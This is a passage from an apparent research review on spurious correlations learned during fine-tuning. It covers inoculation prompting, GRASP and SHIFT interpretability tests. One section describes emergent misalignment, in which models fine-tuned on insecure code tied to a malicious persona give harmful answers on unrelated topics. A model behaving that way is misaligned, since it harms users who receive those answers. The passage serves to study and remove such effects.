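Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on the same collection of restaurant reviews that *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* uses. The model had to score each review's sentiment from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had scores of 3 or 4, and the others had scores of 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this link. A reference model learned from reviews without the link.

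Training on the biased reviews lowered accuracy on the test set. Instructing the model during training to score reviews higher if they mention ambiance recovered most of the loss, averaged over at least 10 training runs. Instructions about an unrelated concept, such as shoe size, helped much less, so using different prompts in training and testing does not fully explain the benefit. Telling the model only at test time that reviews can have any score regardless of category made little difference.

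Because the test set reversed the correlation, a method that made the model mark down reviews for mentioning ambiance would also have scored well. The full-independence constraint in the experiment on smiling faces had this misleading advantage. Here, the inoculated model scored below the reference model and so shows no sign of this overcorrection, but a balanced set would have been a more direct test.

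Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), also in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with two correlated features: the answers were always in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then tended to answer unrelated requests in Spanish and in capitals too. If the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, it tended to answer in Spanish without capitals. The instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn to use capitals less strongly, but this did not happen in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

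Measuring the two behaviors separately shows whether the model learned each one, but not whether it learned a correlation between them. Suppose a model uses Spanish in half of its answers and capital letters in half. A quarter of the answers will have both if the behaviors are independent, and half will if they always occur together. To detect a learned correlation, researchers also need to report the share of answers that have both.

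Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the unwanted behaviour unsurprising, so that training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. Their experiment with invented associations supports this. They first taught a model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" answers in Spanish. Prompts that relied on such an association could then inoculate that model, but not a model that had not learned the association. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that instructions which produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with a correlation of 0.90 in the restaurant experiment.

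Tan and colleagues found that some prompts could still bring out the behaviour after inoculation, including prompts that had not appeared in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that brought it out most strongly put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. This evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models. Even so, a balanced test with ordinary prompts measures what the model does by default, and a learned correlation could reappear with a different prompt.

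### Correlations with a persona

The unwanted factor may be a whole style of behaviour. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a correlation in the data. The instructions used to generate the code asked for hidden flaws of the kind a malicious programmer might write, so every example combined the task with a malicious persona.

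A control experiment from the earlier research supports this explanation. A model trained on the same insecure code, presented in an educational setting, did not become misaligned. This model is a good reference because it learned the same task without the persona.

One remedy is *concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025. Researchers identify a direction in the model's activations that represents the unwanted concept, then remove it while the model trains. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that the pretrained model may also use this direction for good reasons, so removing it can harm performance. Their own method, GRASP, tries to remove the correlation and leave the factor alone:

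1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way with a small update to its weights.
2. Find the main direction of that update in each part of the model, using singular value decomposition.
3. Discard the update and train again, removing the component of each gradient that lies along that direction.

The second step needs no labels, but it relies on the persona leaving a stronger and more consistent trace than the task. The paper proves that, with unlimited data, the direction it finds matches the persona's direction to at least

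1 − 2T / (P√r)

where P is the average strength of the persona's gradients, T that of the task's, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. If the persona is five times as strong as the task and the task has 25 directions, the match is at least 0.92. If the two are equally strong and the task has four directions, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing.

GRASP removed all the measured misalignment from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, while keeping 98% of the model's gain on the task. It reduced misalignment about fivefold in a small model trained on bad medical advice. In a third experiment, financial advice from a right-leaning source had shifted a model's answers on unrelated political topics, and GRASP more than halved the shift.

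In these tests, the researchers asked about unrelated topics, where the persona should not appear. They did not vary the persona and the task independently, as a balanced set would. The results therefore show that the persona no longer spreads to those topics, but not whether the model treats the persona and insecure code as separate when it writes code.

### Testing interpretability tools

The design can also test tools for looking inside a model, because the researcher knows which two factors are correlated. One such tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, represents a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning.

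In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on professional biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

They next found 67 features that contributed to the classifier's predictions and inspected the text in which each was active. They judged 55 irrelevant to the task, mostly because those features concerned gender, and removed them. This method, called SHIFT, uses no further labelled examples. In an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

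The table gives the results on the balanced set. "Gender" is the share of predictions that match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column, calculated from the first two, is the average accuracy for male nurses and female professors.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Male nurses and female professors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
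| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Removing 55 neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 52.3% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 93.6% |

The biased classifier was right about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but it followed gender for about three-quarters of female professors and male nurses. A classifier trained on balanced data did well using the same language model's activations, so the activations contained information about profession that the biased classifier had not used properly.

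Retraining after SHIFT is a demanding test because gender still perfectly predicted the training labels. If the remaining activations had contained an easy clue to gender, the classifier could have learned it again. Instead, its accuracy rose almost to the level reached with balanced training. Removing individual neurons worked much less well, even though this method had the unfair advantage of using the balanced set to choose the neurons.

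SHIFT still needs a person to recognise the factor and know that it is unwanted. Gender is easy to recognise in biographies, but a hospital scanner's magnetic field, as in the breast images, might not produce any feature that a person could interpret.

Later papers have repeated the test with other tools. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a 1.7% gain in profession accuracy from sparse autoencoders specialised for the subject. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares SHIFT with CircuitLasso, a faster way to select features, in three language models. CircuitLasso matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT's profession accuracy with fewer features, and its gender accuracy stayed close to the ideal 50%.

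Karvonen and colleagues (2025) turned the design into a score in SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. It selects the features automatically and calculates how much of the possible improvement their removal achieves:

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

This formula gives 0.86 for SHIFT and 0.44 for removing neurons, using the figures in the table. The score is unreliable when the original classifier is good. If the original classifier scored 90% and the balanced one 93%, a measurement error of one point after removal would change the formula's result by a third.

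A high score also needs a baseline. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with sparse autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. These scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. They might not pass the test with biographies, but the result is a good reason to run the same test on a nearly random autoencoder before concluding that a trained one has found the model's own features.
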